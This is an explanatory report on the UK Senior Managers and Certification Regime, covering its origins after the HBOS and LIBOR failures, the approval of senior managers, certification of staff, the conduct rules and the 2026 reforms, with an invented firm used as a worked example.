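# The design of the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime

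## Why the regime was created and which firms it covers

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) is the body of UK law and regulators' rules that makes named individuals in financial firms answerable for what they run. It first applied to banks, in March 2016, and now covers most firms authorised under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), the main statute of UK financial regulation. Two regulators operate it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. Firms regulated by the FCA alone are called "solo-regulated", and those regulated by both are called "dual-regulated".

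The regime has three parts. Under the senior managers regime, a person needs a regulator's approval before taking one of a firm's top roles, and the firm must record what that person is responsible for. Under the certification regime, the firm itself must check every year that staff below that level who could cause significant harm are fit and proper, meaning honest, competent and financially sound. The conduct rules are short standards of behaviour that bind individuals directly. Regulators can also penalise a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their own area.

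### The Approved Persons Regime and the problem of blame

The UK already had a system for vetting individuals, the Approved Persons Regime. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA and PRA replaced in April 2013, ran it from December 2001. People needed the FSA's approval before performing a "controlled function". Some of these functions carried influence over the whole firm (director, chief executive, head of compliance) and others involved dealing with customers, such as giving investment advice. The FSA could fine an approved person who broke its principles for individuals or was knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm, and it could ban people from the industry.

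The weakness was that the FSA approved people for a type of job, not for a list of duties. Nobody had to record which director was responsible for commercial property lending, or for the risk figures that went to the board. When a bank failed, the FSA had to work backwards from the losses to find someone whose own conduct it could prove had fallen below a reasonable standard. Being in charge of the business that failed was not enough. Large banks make major decisions in committees, so each member could blame the others, and a chief executive could claim never to have been told about the problem. The FSA also had at most three years after learning of misconduct to start a case for a fine, which is a short time to work out how a bank collapsed.

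HBOS became the standard example. The bank, a product of the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, ran short of funding in the autumn of 2008. Taxpayers put in about £20 billion and Lloyds TSB took it over. The FSA penalised one person. In September 2012 it fined Peter Cummings, who had run the corporate lending division, £500,000 and banned him from senior jobs in finance. It took no action against the chairman, Lord Stevenson, or against Sir James Crosby and Andy Hornby, the two chief executives of the period. Yet HBOS had also lost billions on loans in Ireland and Australia and in its treasury arm, none of which Cummings ran. (Royal Bank of Scotland needed an even larger rescue, and the FSA closed its main investigation there in 2010 without penalising the chief executive, Fred Goodwin.)

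HBOS is imperfect evidence against the old law, though, because part of the failure lay in the FSA's choice of whom to pursue, which a new statute does not fix by itself. Andrew Green QC, a barrister whom the regulators asked to review the episode, reported in November 2015 that the FSA had settled on Cummings early without properly considering whether to investigate others. By then it was too late to fine anyone else. The FCA and PRA then considered whether to ban other former HBOS managers, but closed those investigations in 2022 without taking action.

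The LIBOR scandal exposed a gap in the old regime's coverage of junior staff. LIBOR was an interest rate benchmark that banks set by submitting estimates of their own borrowing costs, and contracts worth trillions of pounds depended on it. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million to UK and US authorities because its staff had tried to manipulate the rate. Submitting LIBOR figures was not then a regulated activity, so the people who did it did not need the FSA's approval for that work. Besides failing to hold senior bankers responsible, the old regime therefore missed junior staff who could do a great deal of damage.

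### The Parliamentary Commission and the 2013 Act

Parliament responded to the LIBOR scandal in July 2012 by setting up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a joint committee of MPs and peers under Andrew Tyrie. In its April 2013 report on HBOS, the commission placed the main responsibility for the bank's failure on Stevenson, Crosby and Hornby. In its final report, *Changing banking for good*, published in June 2013, it concluded that senior bankers had too little personal responsibility and had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or sheltering behind collective decisions. It described an "accountability firewall" between those at the top and the misconduct beneath them. It thought the Approved Persons Regime could not be made to work for bankers.

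The commission wanted a Senior Persons Regime in its place that assigned each key responsibility in a bank to a named individual. A separate licensing regime would apply a single set of enforceable standards to the wider group of staff who could seriously harm the bank or its customers. The commission also recommended reversing the usual burden of proof when a bank broke the rules, so that the senior person in charge would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps. Its harsher proposals included a criminal offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank and the power to defer bonuses for up to ten years.

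The government already had a bill in Parliament to make large banks "ring-fence" their high-street business from investment banking. It added most of the commission's proposals on individuals to that bill, which became the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 on 18 December 2013. The Act also did several things that have little to do with individual accountability, such as creating a regulator for payment systems. On individuals, it turned the proposals into law roughly as follows:

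- The Senior Persons Regime became the senior managers regime, with a statement of responsibilities for each approved person.
- The licensing regime became the certification regime, which leaves the vetting to firms.
- The regulators gained a power to make conduct rules for bank staff, including staff who needed no approval.
- The time limit for starting disciplinary cases went from three years to six.
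- The reversed burden of proof went in too, but Parliament replaced it in 2016 with the present duty of responsibility.
- Section 36 created a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail.

The section 36 offence is narrower than the commission's phrase "reckless misconduct" might suggest. A prosecutor has to prove that the manager took a decision, agreed to it or failed to take available steps to stop it, knew that it might cause the institution to fail, and behaved far worse than could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The decision must also have caused the failure. This would be hard to prove for a bank like HBOS, which made many bad lending decisions over several years and then failed in a general funding crisis. The regulators adopted a milder form of the commission's proposal for long bonus deferrals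 in their own pay rules, but it did not become a statutory requirement.

Parliament wrote much of the new regime into FSMA rather than leaving the detail to the regulators. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) attributes this to low confidence in regulatory oversight after the crisis. The choice was understandable given how the FSA had handled HBOS, but it means the regulators cannot relax some of the more burdensome requirements, such as annual certification, until Parliament changes the Act.

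### From banks to almost everyone

The regime started on 7 March 2016 for banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms. Insurers began under the lighter Senior Insurance Managers Regime, which the PRA phased in from January 2016 and which took full effect that March. It required the people running insurers to be approved and their responsibilities to be recorded, but it did not include a full certification regime. Insurers moved to the full SM&CR on 10 December 2018.

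The commission had studied banks, but by then the Treasury had decided to extend the regime across financial services. It announced this in October 2015, and the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 provided the legal basis. Solo-regulated firms, about 47,000 by the FCA's estimate at the time, joined on 9 December 2019. They had another year to complete their first certifications, a deadline later extended to 31 March 2021 because of the pandemic.

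The regime does not yet cover appointed representatives, which are businesses that sell financial products under another firm's authorisation. They remain under what is left of the Approved Persons Regime, but the new legislation would bring them in. Parliament also legislated in 2023 for a parallel regime covering clearing houses, securities depositories and exchanges, but it is not yet in force.

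Cryptoasset firms will be the next to come under the regime. The FCA's board made the rules for the sector on 25 June 2026, and the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026) gives 25 October 2027 as the date they take effect. The SM&CR will apply in full to authorised cryptoasset firms, with minor modifications, according to *SMCR+ View* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. One modification lets firms opt for different treatment on certification until the FCA decides the future of that part of the regime. The FCA did not accept the argument that crypto businesses are too global for this kind of accountability, and it expects the chief compliance and anti-money-laundering managers to be based in the UK.

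### Three tiers for solo-regulated firms

The regime was built for banks that had needed rescuing, and it did not obviously suit a car dealer that arranges finance or a financial adviser working alone. The FCA therefore sorted solo-regulated firms into tiers, so that the demands rise with a firm's size and the harm it could do.

Limited scope firms face the fewest requirements. They include many sole traders, firms with only a limited permission for consumer credit, and businesses for which insurance broking is a sideline. They need few approved senior managers (often one, sometimes none) and have no prescribed responsibilities to allocate. Core firms are the default category and apply the standard version of all three parts. Enhanced firms, which the FCA expected to be fewer than one in a hundred, face requirements closer to those for banks. More roles need approval, every area of the business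 must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, and the firm must keep a map of who reports to whom.

A firm enters the enhanced tier if it meets any one of several tests. On 10 July 2026 the FCA raised some of the financial thresholds by 30%, in line with inflation since it first set them. The new thresholds given here are the old ones plus 30% and are approximate.

| Test for the enhanced tier | Before 10 July 2026 | From 10 July 2026 |
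|---|---|---|
| Assets under management (three-year average) | £50 billion | about £65 billion |
| Yearly revenue from regulated intermediary business (three-year average) | £35 million | about £45 million |
| Yearly revenue from regulated consumer credit lending (three-year average) | £100 million | about £130 million |
| Regulated mortgages outstanding, for lenders and administrators that are not banks | 10,000 | 10,000 |

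Firms that hold very large amounts of client money or assets also count as enhanced, as do investment firms that meet a separate test of significance. A firm that crosses a threshold has a year to comply, and a smaller firm can opt into a higher tier.

The use of financial thresholds to sort firms into tiers is open to dispute. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation wanted thresholds that track risk and complexity, while others wanted a 50% rise or, for the test on assets under management, an index of asset prices. In its April 2026 policy statement, *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review*, the FCA kept to financial criteria and adjustments for general inflation because they are simple and firms can apply them consistently. That seems reasonable for a rule that tens of thousands of firms must read, though a small firm with a risky business can stay in the core tier while a large,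 low-risk one does not. The FCA will now update the thresholds every five years and plans to look again at the mortgage and significance tests.

### The reform so far

The current overhaul began in December 2022, when the government announced a review. In March 2023 the Treasury issued a call for evidence, and the FCA and PRA published a joint discussion paper. Respondents broadly agreed that the regime worked but complained about approvals, certification and paperwork. Little changed until 15 July 2025, when Chancellor Rachel Reeves announced the "Leeds Reforms". According to the law firm HSF Kramer, these set the aim of cutting the regime's regulatory burden by 50%. The Treasury and both regulators opened consultations that month.

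They split the work according to what the law already allowed. Phase 1 consists of changes that the regulators could make under their existing powers. The regulators published the final rules on 22 April 2026. Most took effect on 24 April, and the remaining FCA changes, including the new thresholds, took effect on 10 July. The changes are modest, which the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) attributes largely to the constraints of FSMA.

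Phase 2 is the larger part, and much of it depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill. The Bill would remove the certification regime from FSMA, along with the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities, conduct rule training and breach reporting. It would also let the regulators accept notification of some senior appointments instead of requiring prior approval. In most of these areas, the Bill leaves the regulators to decide what replaces the old requirements.

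The government introduced the Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, and peers gave it a second reading on 8 June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27* (2026). It reached the Commons on 15 September. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that a Public Bill Committee was considering it in late November and that MPs were still tabling amendments on 27 November. Report stage and third reading follow, then the Lords' consideration of any Commons amendments, and then Royal Assent. Simmons & Simmons thought in July that the Bill might become law before the end of 2026, but there now seems to be little time left for that.

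The FCA and PRA did not wait for it, and opened their Phase 2 consultations on 22 October 2026. The proposals would remove formal certification requirements for about 139,000 people and cut the number of senior manager approvals. The FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance underwriters at Lloyd's of London, has already called for faster implementation (Recamara, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, 2026).

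Repealing the certification provisions requires Royal Assent, and the Treasury has undertaken to time the repeal to match the regulators' replacement rules so that there is no gap between them. Until the repeal, firms must still certify their staff every year.

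## How senior managers are approved and their responsibilities recorded

When a firm fills a top job, it first works out whether the job includes a senior management function (SMF). An SMF is a numbered role, such as chief executive (SMF1), that a person may hold only with the regulator's approval, except as temporary cover. Job titles don't settle this, so a managing partner who runs the business from day to day may well count as its chief executive. One person can hold several functions at once.

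### Which jobs need approval

The list of functions is much longer for enhanced firms than for core firms.

| Group | Functions at an enhanced firm | Of these, functions at a core firm |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Chief executive (SMF1), chief finance (SMF2), executive director (SMF3), chief operations (SMF24), partner (SMF27) | SMF1, SMF3, SMF27 |
| Oversight | Chair of the board (SMF9), chairs of the risk, audit, remuneration and nomination committees (SMF10 to SMF13), senior independent director (SMF14) | SMF9 |
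| Control | Chief risk (SMF4), head of internal audit (SMF5), compliance oversight (SMF16), money laundering reporting officer (SMF17) | SMF16, SMF17 |
| Other | Group entity senior manager (SMF7), other overall responsibility (SMF18) | None |

Banks and insurers have a similar list with some specialist additions, such as the head of a key business area (SMF6) and the chief actuary (SMF20). A non-executive director needs no approval unless they chair the board or one of these committees, or are the senior independent director.

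SMF18 is a catch-all function for someone who has overall responsibility for part of the firm but holds no other senior management function, such as a head of technology in a firm without a chief operations officer. Firms were unsure how far down the hierarchy it applied, and some sought approval for people who did not need it. The FCA issued guidance in April 2026 to reduce these unnecessary applications. A draft required the holder to have "equal status" to the executive directors, but the FCA removed the phrase after firms with complex group structures objected. The FCA still expects the holder to be the most senior person reporting to the governing body.

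SMF7 covers people outside the firm who in practice help to run it. For example, an executive at the parent company may set the firm's strategy or budget without having a job at the firm. They need approval if they have significant influence over how the firm conducts its regulated business. The FCA has issued guidance intended to bring fewer people into SMF7, although some respondents doubted that it would. They also complained that the PRA had consulted on a different approach to the same function. The FCA replied that the two regulators have different statutory objectives and that their changes do not conflict, but some groups still have to apply both approaches.

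A related argument concerns how far the regime should extend to a firm's owners. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that if the PRA wants stronger powers over owners, it should change the controllers regime, under which regulators vet people who acquire large stakes in firms. HSF Kramer objects to adding these powers through the current SM&CR reforms because those reforms are mostly meant to reduce regulation.

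### Checking the candidate

Before applying for a senior manager's approval, a firm must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper under a three-part test. FSMA places this duty on the firm, so the firm cannot put forward a candidate it has doubts about and leave the regulator to decide.

Honesty, integrity and reputation come first in the FCA's guidance. The firm obtains a criminal records check and references from past employers, and asks about earlier investigations, dismissals and disqualifications as a company director. Whether a conviction bars a candidate depends on how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it is relevant to the job. Concealing an old offence may damage the application more than the offence itself would have. Since April 2026, criminal records checks have been valid for six months instead of three, and a firm no longer needs a new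 one for a senior manager who moves to another SMF in the same firm or group.

The firm assesses competence and capability by comparing the candidate's career history, qualifications and interview performance with a description of the job. A good candidate may still have gaps; a banker joining an insurer, for example, might know little about reserving. The firm would then send the regulator a learning plan with its application. The firm also has to consider whether the candidate has enough time for the role, which matters most for non-executives with several other posts.

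To assess a candidate's financial soundness, the firm looks for bankruptcy, unpaid court judgments and arrangements with creditors. It does not have to ask how wealthy the candidate is, and having little money does not count against them.

### The application and the decision

The firm applies for the candidate's approval. The application must include a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that individual senior manager will be responsible for. The Approved Persons Regime had no equivalent. At a dual-regulated firm, the application goes to whichever regulator designated the function. For example, the PRA leads on the approval of a bank's chief executive but needs the FCA's consent, while the FCA alone decides on the head of compliance.

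The regulator may approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that they are fit and proper. It can attach conditions, such as completing certain training within six months, or approve someone for a limited period, which suits an interim appointment. If it intends to refuse, it must first issue a warning notice. The firm or the candidate can respond and later take the case to the Upper Tribunal. Applications seldom get that far, because firms tend to withdraw them once they learn that refusal is likely. The number of formal refusals therefore understates how many unsuitable candidates the process stops.

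FSMA gives the regulator three months to decide an application. According to quarterly figures that the FCA quoted in April 2026, it decided 99.7% of applications within that time and 94.7% within two months, which the government has proposed as the new statutory deadline. These periods exclude time spent waiting for further information the regulator has required from the firm, so some candidates wait longer.

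Paperwork now seems to be a bigger complaint than delay. Respondents to the FCA's consultation acknowledged that decisions had sped up, but some said that the forms were still too long and required supporting documents of little value. The FCA plans to cut and combine those documents in Phase 2.

### Temporary cover

The 12-week rule allows someone without approval to cover for a senior manager whose absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen, such as one who falls ill or leaves suddenly. Until April 2026, a firm that wanted the cover to last longer had to obtain approval within those 12 weeks. The regulators had three months to decide, so a firm that applied on the first day could still run out of time.

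The firm now has 12 weeks to submit an application, and the person covering the role can stay in it until the regulator decides. Some respondents wanted six months, arguing that 12 weeks is too short to recruit a permanent successor. The FCA refused because the firm can apply for approval of an interim manager while it keeps looking. That is a fair answer, although the firm may have to apply twice to fill one vacancy.

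In exchange for the extra time, the person covering must now follow the conduct rules for senior managers. If that person breaks one, a solo-regulated firm must tell the FCA as soon as practicable instead of waiting for its annual report. The PRA has its own reporting rule for dual-regulated firms.

### Dividing up the firm

The regulator approves a person for a specific function, but uses the allocation of responsibilities to identify whom to ask when something goes wrong. This allocation has two layers.

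A prescribed responsibility is one on the regulators' list that a firm must give to a named senior manager. The FCA's short list for core firms includes the firm's policies against financial crime, its compliance with the rules on client money and assets, and its performance of its duties under the SM&CR itself. Enhanced firms have further responsibilities to assign, such as maintaining the business model and protecting the independence of internal audit. The holder should be the most senior person responsible for managing the area concerned. The FCA's 2026 guidance sets out which functions are most likely to suit each responsibility and which would be harder to justify. If a function is in neither group for a given responsibility, the FCA says that it is no more or less suitable than others, and the firm should choose the holder by seniority.

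The second layer applies only to enhanced firms and most dual-regulated ones. Every activity, business area and management function except the legal department must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it. That person answers to the board for the area, briefs the board on it and brings decisions about it to the board, but need not manage it day to day. This layer covers areas, such as technology or marketing, that are not on the FCA's list of prescribed responsibilities. The FCA exempted the legal department in 2019, partly because a head of legal might be unable to defend their own conduct without revealing confidential legal advice.

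A firm should normally give each prescribed responsibility to one person. Two people can share one for a good reason, such as a job share or a handover, and each is then answerable for all of it. Splitting a responsibility gives each person only part of it, with the risk that some of it is assigned to no one. The FCA used to discourage splitting, but its new guidance describes when it may be appropriate. The law firm DAC Beachcroft summarises these cases as "limited circumstances" involving two managers.

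Enhanced and dual-regulated firms must also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that shows how responsibilities and reporting lines fit together across the firm. The individual statements cannot show this, because each one may be clear and accurate while the full set still leaves an area with no owner or with two.

### An invented firm

Harbour Vale is an invented investment platform in the enhanced tier. It has nine senior managers:

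- the chair (SMF9)
- a non-executive who chairs the audit and risk committees (SMF10 and SMF11)
- the chief executive (SMF1) and the finance director (SMF2), who both sit on the board and so also hold SMF3
- the chief risk officer (SMF4)
- the head of internal audit (SMF5)
- the chief operations officer (SMF24)
- the head of compliance, who is also the money laundering reporting officer (SMF16 and SMF17)
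- the head of the client platform (SMF18)

Each manager drafts their own statement, and the company secretary then puts the drafts together on the map.

| Area | First draft | Fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The operations officer has "internal systems" and the platform head has "the platform business" | Gap: nobody has the customer app, which an outside supplier runs | The operations officer takes all technology, including systems that suppliers run |
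| Financial crime | The risk officer and the head of compliance each have "financial crime policies" | Overlap: two owners, with no reason given for sharing | The head of compliance holds the prescribed responsibility alone |
| Client money | The finance director has compliance with the client money rules | None | None |

The gap is the more dangerous fault. If the app failed for three days, the operations officer could say that it was not an internal system, the platform head could say that their job was to win and keep clients, and each would have a draft statement to support them. With the correction, one person, the operations officer, has to ask whether the supplier has a tested backup and tell the board if it does not, even without being an expert in the supplier's software.

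Harbour Vale could instead have settled the overlap by giving the financial crime responsibility to the risk officer, who would then also have to supervise the money laundering reporting officer. It is simpler to leave the whole responsibility with the head of compliance, who runs the financial crime team and reports directly to the chief executive. The risk officer still includes financial crime in reports on the firm's overall risks, and the revised statement should describe only that task.

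The finance director is rightly responsible for client money, but the operations staff who check every day that the money in client accounts matches the firm's records work for the operations officer. The map should therefore show that these staff report to the finance director on this task. Otherwise the finance director is answerable for work they have no reliable way of seeing.

Suppose the finance director goes on sick leave on 1 February 2027 and a deputy without approval steps in. Harbour Vale has until late April to apply for approval if it needs the cover to continue. The deputy can run the finance department in the meantime but cannot take over the client money responsibility, because a prescribed responsibility must go to an approved senior manager. The firm gives it to the operations officer instead. It could also have chosen the platform head, because SMF18 holders at solo-regulated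 firms have been able to take any prescribed responsibility since 10 July 2026. DAC Beachcroft gives another manager's absence as an example of when this would be useful.

Harbour Vale must now revise the operations officer's statement and the map, but it no longer has to submit each change as it happens. Since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to report changes, and if there are several in that time they submit only the latest version. The regulators first proposed that dual-regulated firms should submit every version, but dropped the idea. If the finance director returns in May and takes back responsibility for client money, the latest statements will look like the old ones and will not show that someone else was responsible in March. Because firms must still keep the full record, some respondents thought the change would save them only a modest amount of work. Others preferred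 the old system because they feared missed deadlines and statements that no longer matched the map.

### From approval to notification

Under the regime, the regulator approves senior managers in advance. In the 2024–25 financial year, the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA 5,264. In its July 2025 consultation, HM Treasury argued that too many roles needed this approval, and that the number could fall significantly without undermining the regime's aims. It proposed giving the regulators more freedom in how they define senior management functions, and letting firms fill some of them by doing their own checks and notifying the regulator.

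The Financial Services and Markets Bill would create this second route. Simmons & Simmons describe this as a "dual-track system", in which the regulators' rules determine which functions need approval and which need only notification. A notified manager would still have all the obligations of a senior manager. The firm would still have to assess whether the person was fit and proper, but they could start work without the regulator's approval.

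In their consultations of 22 October 2026, the regulators set out how they would use the power. EconoTimes reported that notification would replace approval for some functions at dual-regulated and enhanced firms. These firms have the longest lists of functions, so they have the most to gain. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) describes the expected fall in the number of roles facing enhanced checks as significant.

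Some lawyers have warned that notification could create openings for "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. There are good reasons to take the warning seriously. A hiring firm can check criminal records and ask for references, but it may not know that the FCA has an open investigation into the candidate's last employer. At present, the firm has to satisfy the regulator before the candidate can start. Under notification, the regulator would have to spot the problem itself and then build a case against someone already in the job. Notification would also end the quiet withdrawals of applications that now keep some weak candidates out.

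The FCA accepts that less oversight could leave the regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, EconoTimes reported. It argues that firms would still have to vet candidates, and that notified managers would still be subject to the conduct rules and to penalties under the duty of responsibility. The threat of a penalty may make an honest manager more careful, but it does not help a firm recognise a dishonest candidate. The regulators would have a more direct safeguard because, as the law firm HFW points out, they could still require particular firms to seek prior approval for a function that others can simply notify. That should work for firms with a known record of poor hiring, but it would help less when a plausible candidate deceives a well-run firm.

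The risk the change adds will depend on which functions move to notification. Notification seems easy to defend for a committee chair whom the FCA has already approved at two other firms, but much harder to defend for an outsider taking charge of a bank's operations.

The Bill would also repeal FSMA's detailed provisions on statements. HFW explains that the present law can force firms to update statements for minor or temporary changes, and that respondents wanted updates only for material or permanent ones. Statements would remain after the repeal, and the FCA has said it will look at less frequent submissions and simpler maps. It has also warned that its new flexibility on splitting responsibilities and giving them to SMF18 holders may not last, so a firm that reorganises around it now might have to reorganise again.

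The consultations close on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of that year and proposes to bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament has passed the Bill. Until then, firms must still seek approval for every SMF.

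## How firms certify other staff and what the conduct rules require

Pension advisers, traders and managers of lending teams can all do serious damage, but for most of them the employer decides whether they are fit for the job, and no regulator has to approve them.

Firms, not the regulators, certify these staff partly because there are so many of them. The regulators approve about 6,400 senior manager applications a year, whereas roughly 139,000 people hold certified roles and each needs a new decision every year. An employer also knows things that an application form would not show, such as the state of an adviser's files or the number of complaints about them. The Parliamentary Commission had also criticised the Approved Persons Regime for checking people mainly when they were first approved. Under certification, a firm cannot use an old regulatory approval as proof that someone is still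 suitable. The Investment Association (2020), which represents fund managers, described the regime to its members as "owned by the firm and not the regulator".

A firm has a financial reason to be lenient when it assesses its best-selling adviser, and the regulator does not normally see the assessment.

### Which jobs need a certificate

Section 63E of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires a firm to take reasonable care that no employee performs a specified function without a valid certificate. The regulators can specify a function only if it does not already need their approval and involves, or might involve, a risk of significant harm to the firm or its customers. "Employee" includes contractors who work under the firm's supervision, so the rule also covers freelance traders whom a bank supervises.

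The FCA has specified eight functions.

| Certification function | Who it covers, in outline |
|---|---|
| Client asset oversight | The person who oversees the protection of clients' money and investments, at firms that hold larger amounts |
| Proprietary trader | Staff who trade with the firm's own money |
| Significant management | Heads of important business units who are not senior managers |
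| Functions requiring qualifications | Mortgage advisers, retail investment advisers and others who must pass exams |
| Managers of certification employees | Anyone who supervises certified staff without being a senior manager |
| Material risk takers | Staff whose decisions can materially change the firm's risks |
| Client-dealing | Staff who advise clients on investments, or deal or arrange deals for them |
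| Algorithmic trading | Staff who approve trading algorithms or monitor them |

The PRA has its own rules for banks, building societies and credit unions. At banks, these rules cover "significant risk takers", a category much like the FCA's material risk takers.

One person can fall into several of these groups. A senior bond trader might deal with clients, supervise other traders and be a material risk taker. Since 10 July 2026, firms have not had to certify the same person for overlapping functions. The FCA expected this change to cut the number of certification roles by about 15%.

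### The yearly decision

The firm applies the same fit and proper test as for a senior manager, but assesses the person against the job they do. Section 63F requires it to consider their qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics. For an investment adviser, this might mean checking that their professional qualification is current, reading a sample of their advice and looking at complaints.

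If the firm is satisfied, it issues a certificate that states this and describes the part of the business in which the person will work. The certificate lasts for up to 12 months. According to the FCA's *SYSC 27.2 Requirements of the certification regime*, a firm can set a shorter period, and one certificate can describe several functions in broad terms. If someone moves during the year to a role that needs different skills or qualifications, the firm should assess them before they start rather than wait for the annual review.

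Most certified staff do much the same job every year, and firms complained about repeating the full certification process for them. In its April 2026 guidance, the FCA therefore confirmed that firms can do less when nothing has changed, make the decision part of annual appraisals, and email the certificate. Respondents welcomed this, but some did not want to redesign a process that Phase 2 might abolish.

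A firm that refuses a certificate must tell the person in writing what action it proposes to take and why. The person cannot start the function or, if they already perform it, continue after their current certificate expires. The firm does not have to dismiss them and might instead retrain them or move them to a job that needs no certificate. It should also consider whether the facts call for a report to the FCA.

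Someone refused a certificate cannot appeal to the Upper Tribunal, as a rejected candidate for a senior manager role could. If they lose their job, they may be able to claim unfair dismissal, but an employment tribunal would assess whether the employer acted reasonably rather than decide for itself whether the person is fit and proper. This gives them little protection, given that a refusal can also hurt their chances of getting another job.

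### References and the public directory

Before the regime, a firm could let a troublesome trader resign and then give the next employer only the dates of employment. In 2015 the Fair and Effective Markets Review, which the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA ran after the LIBOR scandal, recommended compulsory references to stop such people moving from firm to firm undetected.

A firm must now seek references covering the past six years before it fills a senior manager or certified role or appoints a board director. It has to ask all the candidate's employers in that period, including those outside finance, although only firms under the regime have to answer in the regulators' standard form. That form covers:

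- the jobs the person held
- any conclusion that they were not fit and proper
- any breach of the conduct rules that led to disciplinary action, with the facts
- anything else that might reasonably be relevant to their fitness

The former employer's reference normally covers the past six years, but there is no time limit for serious misconduct. The employer cannot sign a settlement agreement that promises to leave such matters out. If it later learns something that would have changed the reference, it must update the reference for the person's current employer. This duty ends six years after the person left.

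References are harder to write when someone resigns during an investigation. Suppose a dealer at Harbour Vale, the invented investment platform, resigns in March 2027 while the firm is investigating whether they placed trades without clients' permission, and a new employer asks for a reference. FCA guidance now gives Harbour Vale four weeks to reply, down from six, and sets out what to consider when deciding whether to mention the unfinished investigation. If Harbour Vale leaves it out and then finds in May that the dealer did place the trades without permission, the firm has to send an update.

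Some respondents to the FCA's consultation worried about the disclosure of unproven allegations. Employers also have a legal reason to be careful, because the House of Lords held in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), a case about an insurance salesman, that they owe former staff a duty of care when writing references. The FCA kept its guidance because it thought recruiting firms needed to know about relevant suspicions, and because firms already make these judgements case by case. The former employer therefore decides what to disclose, and two firms with the same facts could write quite different references.

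The FCA created a public directory of certified staff, directors who are not senior managers, and some others who deal with customers. Most advisers would otherwise have disappeared from the FCA's public register when certification replaced approval for them, and customers would have had no official way to check that a caller worked for the firm they named. The directory lists people's past and present roles and employers, and it serves employers as well as customers.

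Firms have seven working days to update the directory when someone leaves. Since April 2026 they have had 20 working days to report most other changes. The FCA kept the shorter deadline for leavers because the risk of fraud is higher when a former adviser still appears to work for a firm. The directory is much less useful for spotting a poor record, since it does not give a firm's reasons for dismissing someone. A recruiter might notice a suspicious gap in someone's work history, but would need the reference to find out the reason for it.

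### The conduct rules

The conduct rules cover nearly everyone at a firm, including staff who do not need a certificate. The exceptions are people whose work is not specific to finance, such as cleaners, caterers, receptionists, security guards and post-room staff. Firms must tell everyone else which rules apply to them and train them on those rules.

There are six individual rules:

1. Act with integrity.
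2. Act with due skill, care and diligence.
3. Be open and cooperative with regulators.
4. Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly.
5. Observe proper standards of market conduct.
6. Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

The sixth conduct rule dates from 2023 and accompanies the Consumer Duty, the FCA's higher standard for firms that serve retail customers. Where the sixth rule applies, it replaces the fourth.

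Senior managers have four more:

1. Take reasonable steps to ensure that your part of the business is controlled effectively.
2. Take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with regulatory requirements.
3. Take reasonable steps to delegate only to suitable people, and oversee what they do.
4. Disclose to the regulators anything of which they would reasonably expect notice.

The last of these goes further than the individual rule on openness. A junior employee can mostly comply by answering the regulator's questions honestly, but a senior manager has to volunteer information. Unlike the other three, this rule also applies to board directors who are not senior managers.

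The firm makes the initial decision on whether someone has broken a conduct rule. It must report the breach to the regulator if it responds with a formal written warning, suspension, dismissal, a pay cut or recovery of past pay. Suspending someone only while the firm investigates does not count. The firm must report a senior manager's breach within seven business days. It reports breaches by other staff once a year, by the end of October, for the 12 months to the end of August. Other rules may require a separate, immediate report of serious matters.

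This makes the figures hard to interpret. A strict firm that issues many written warnings will report more breaches than a lax one that deals with misconduct informally, even if the strict firm's staff behave better. The FCA had proposed longer guidance on which breaches to report, but dropped that part after a significant minority of respondents called it unhelpful.

### Bullying, harassment and violence

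Until recently, the conduct rules for non-banks covered only conduct connected with the firm's financial activities, though the rules for banks were broader. A manager at a non-bank who harassed a colleague might have broken employment law without clearly breaking an FCA rule.

Since 1 September 2026 the rules at non-banks have also covered serious bullying, harassment and violence towards colleagues. The test is based on equality law and covers unwanted conduct that violates a colleague's dignity or creates an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. Unlike the Equality Act, it does not require the conduct to relate to a characteristic such as sex or race. The new rule does not apply to misconduct before that date.

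Suppose a marketing manager at Harbour Vale repeatedly makes sexual comments to a junior colleague in team meetings and continues after the colleague objects. This conduct falls within the rule and would probably breach the first individual rule, which requires integrity. A more senior manager who knew about the comments and did nothing might breach the second, which requires skill and care.

If the marketing manager instead sends abusive messages to a former partner who has never worked in finance, the conduct rules do not apply, because the messages are part of the manager's private life. If the manager holds a certified role, Harbour Vale may still have to consider the messages when it next decides whether the manager is fit and proper, particularly if there is a conviction. Firms do not have to monitor their employees' private lives for such conduct.

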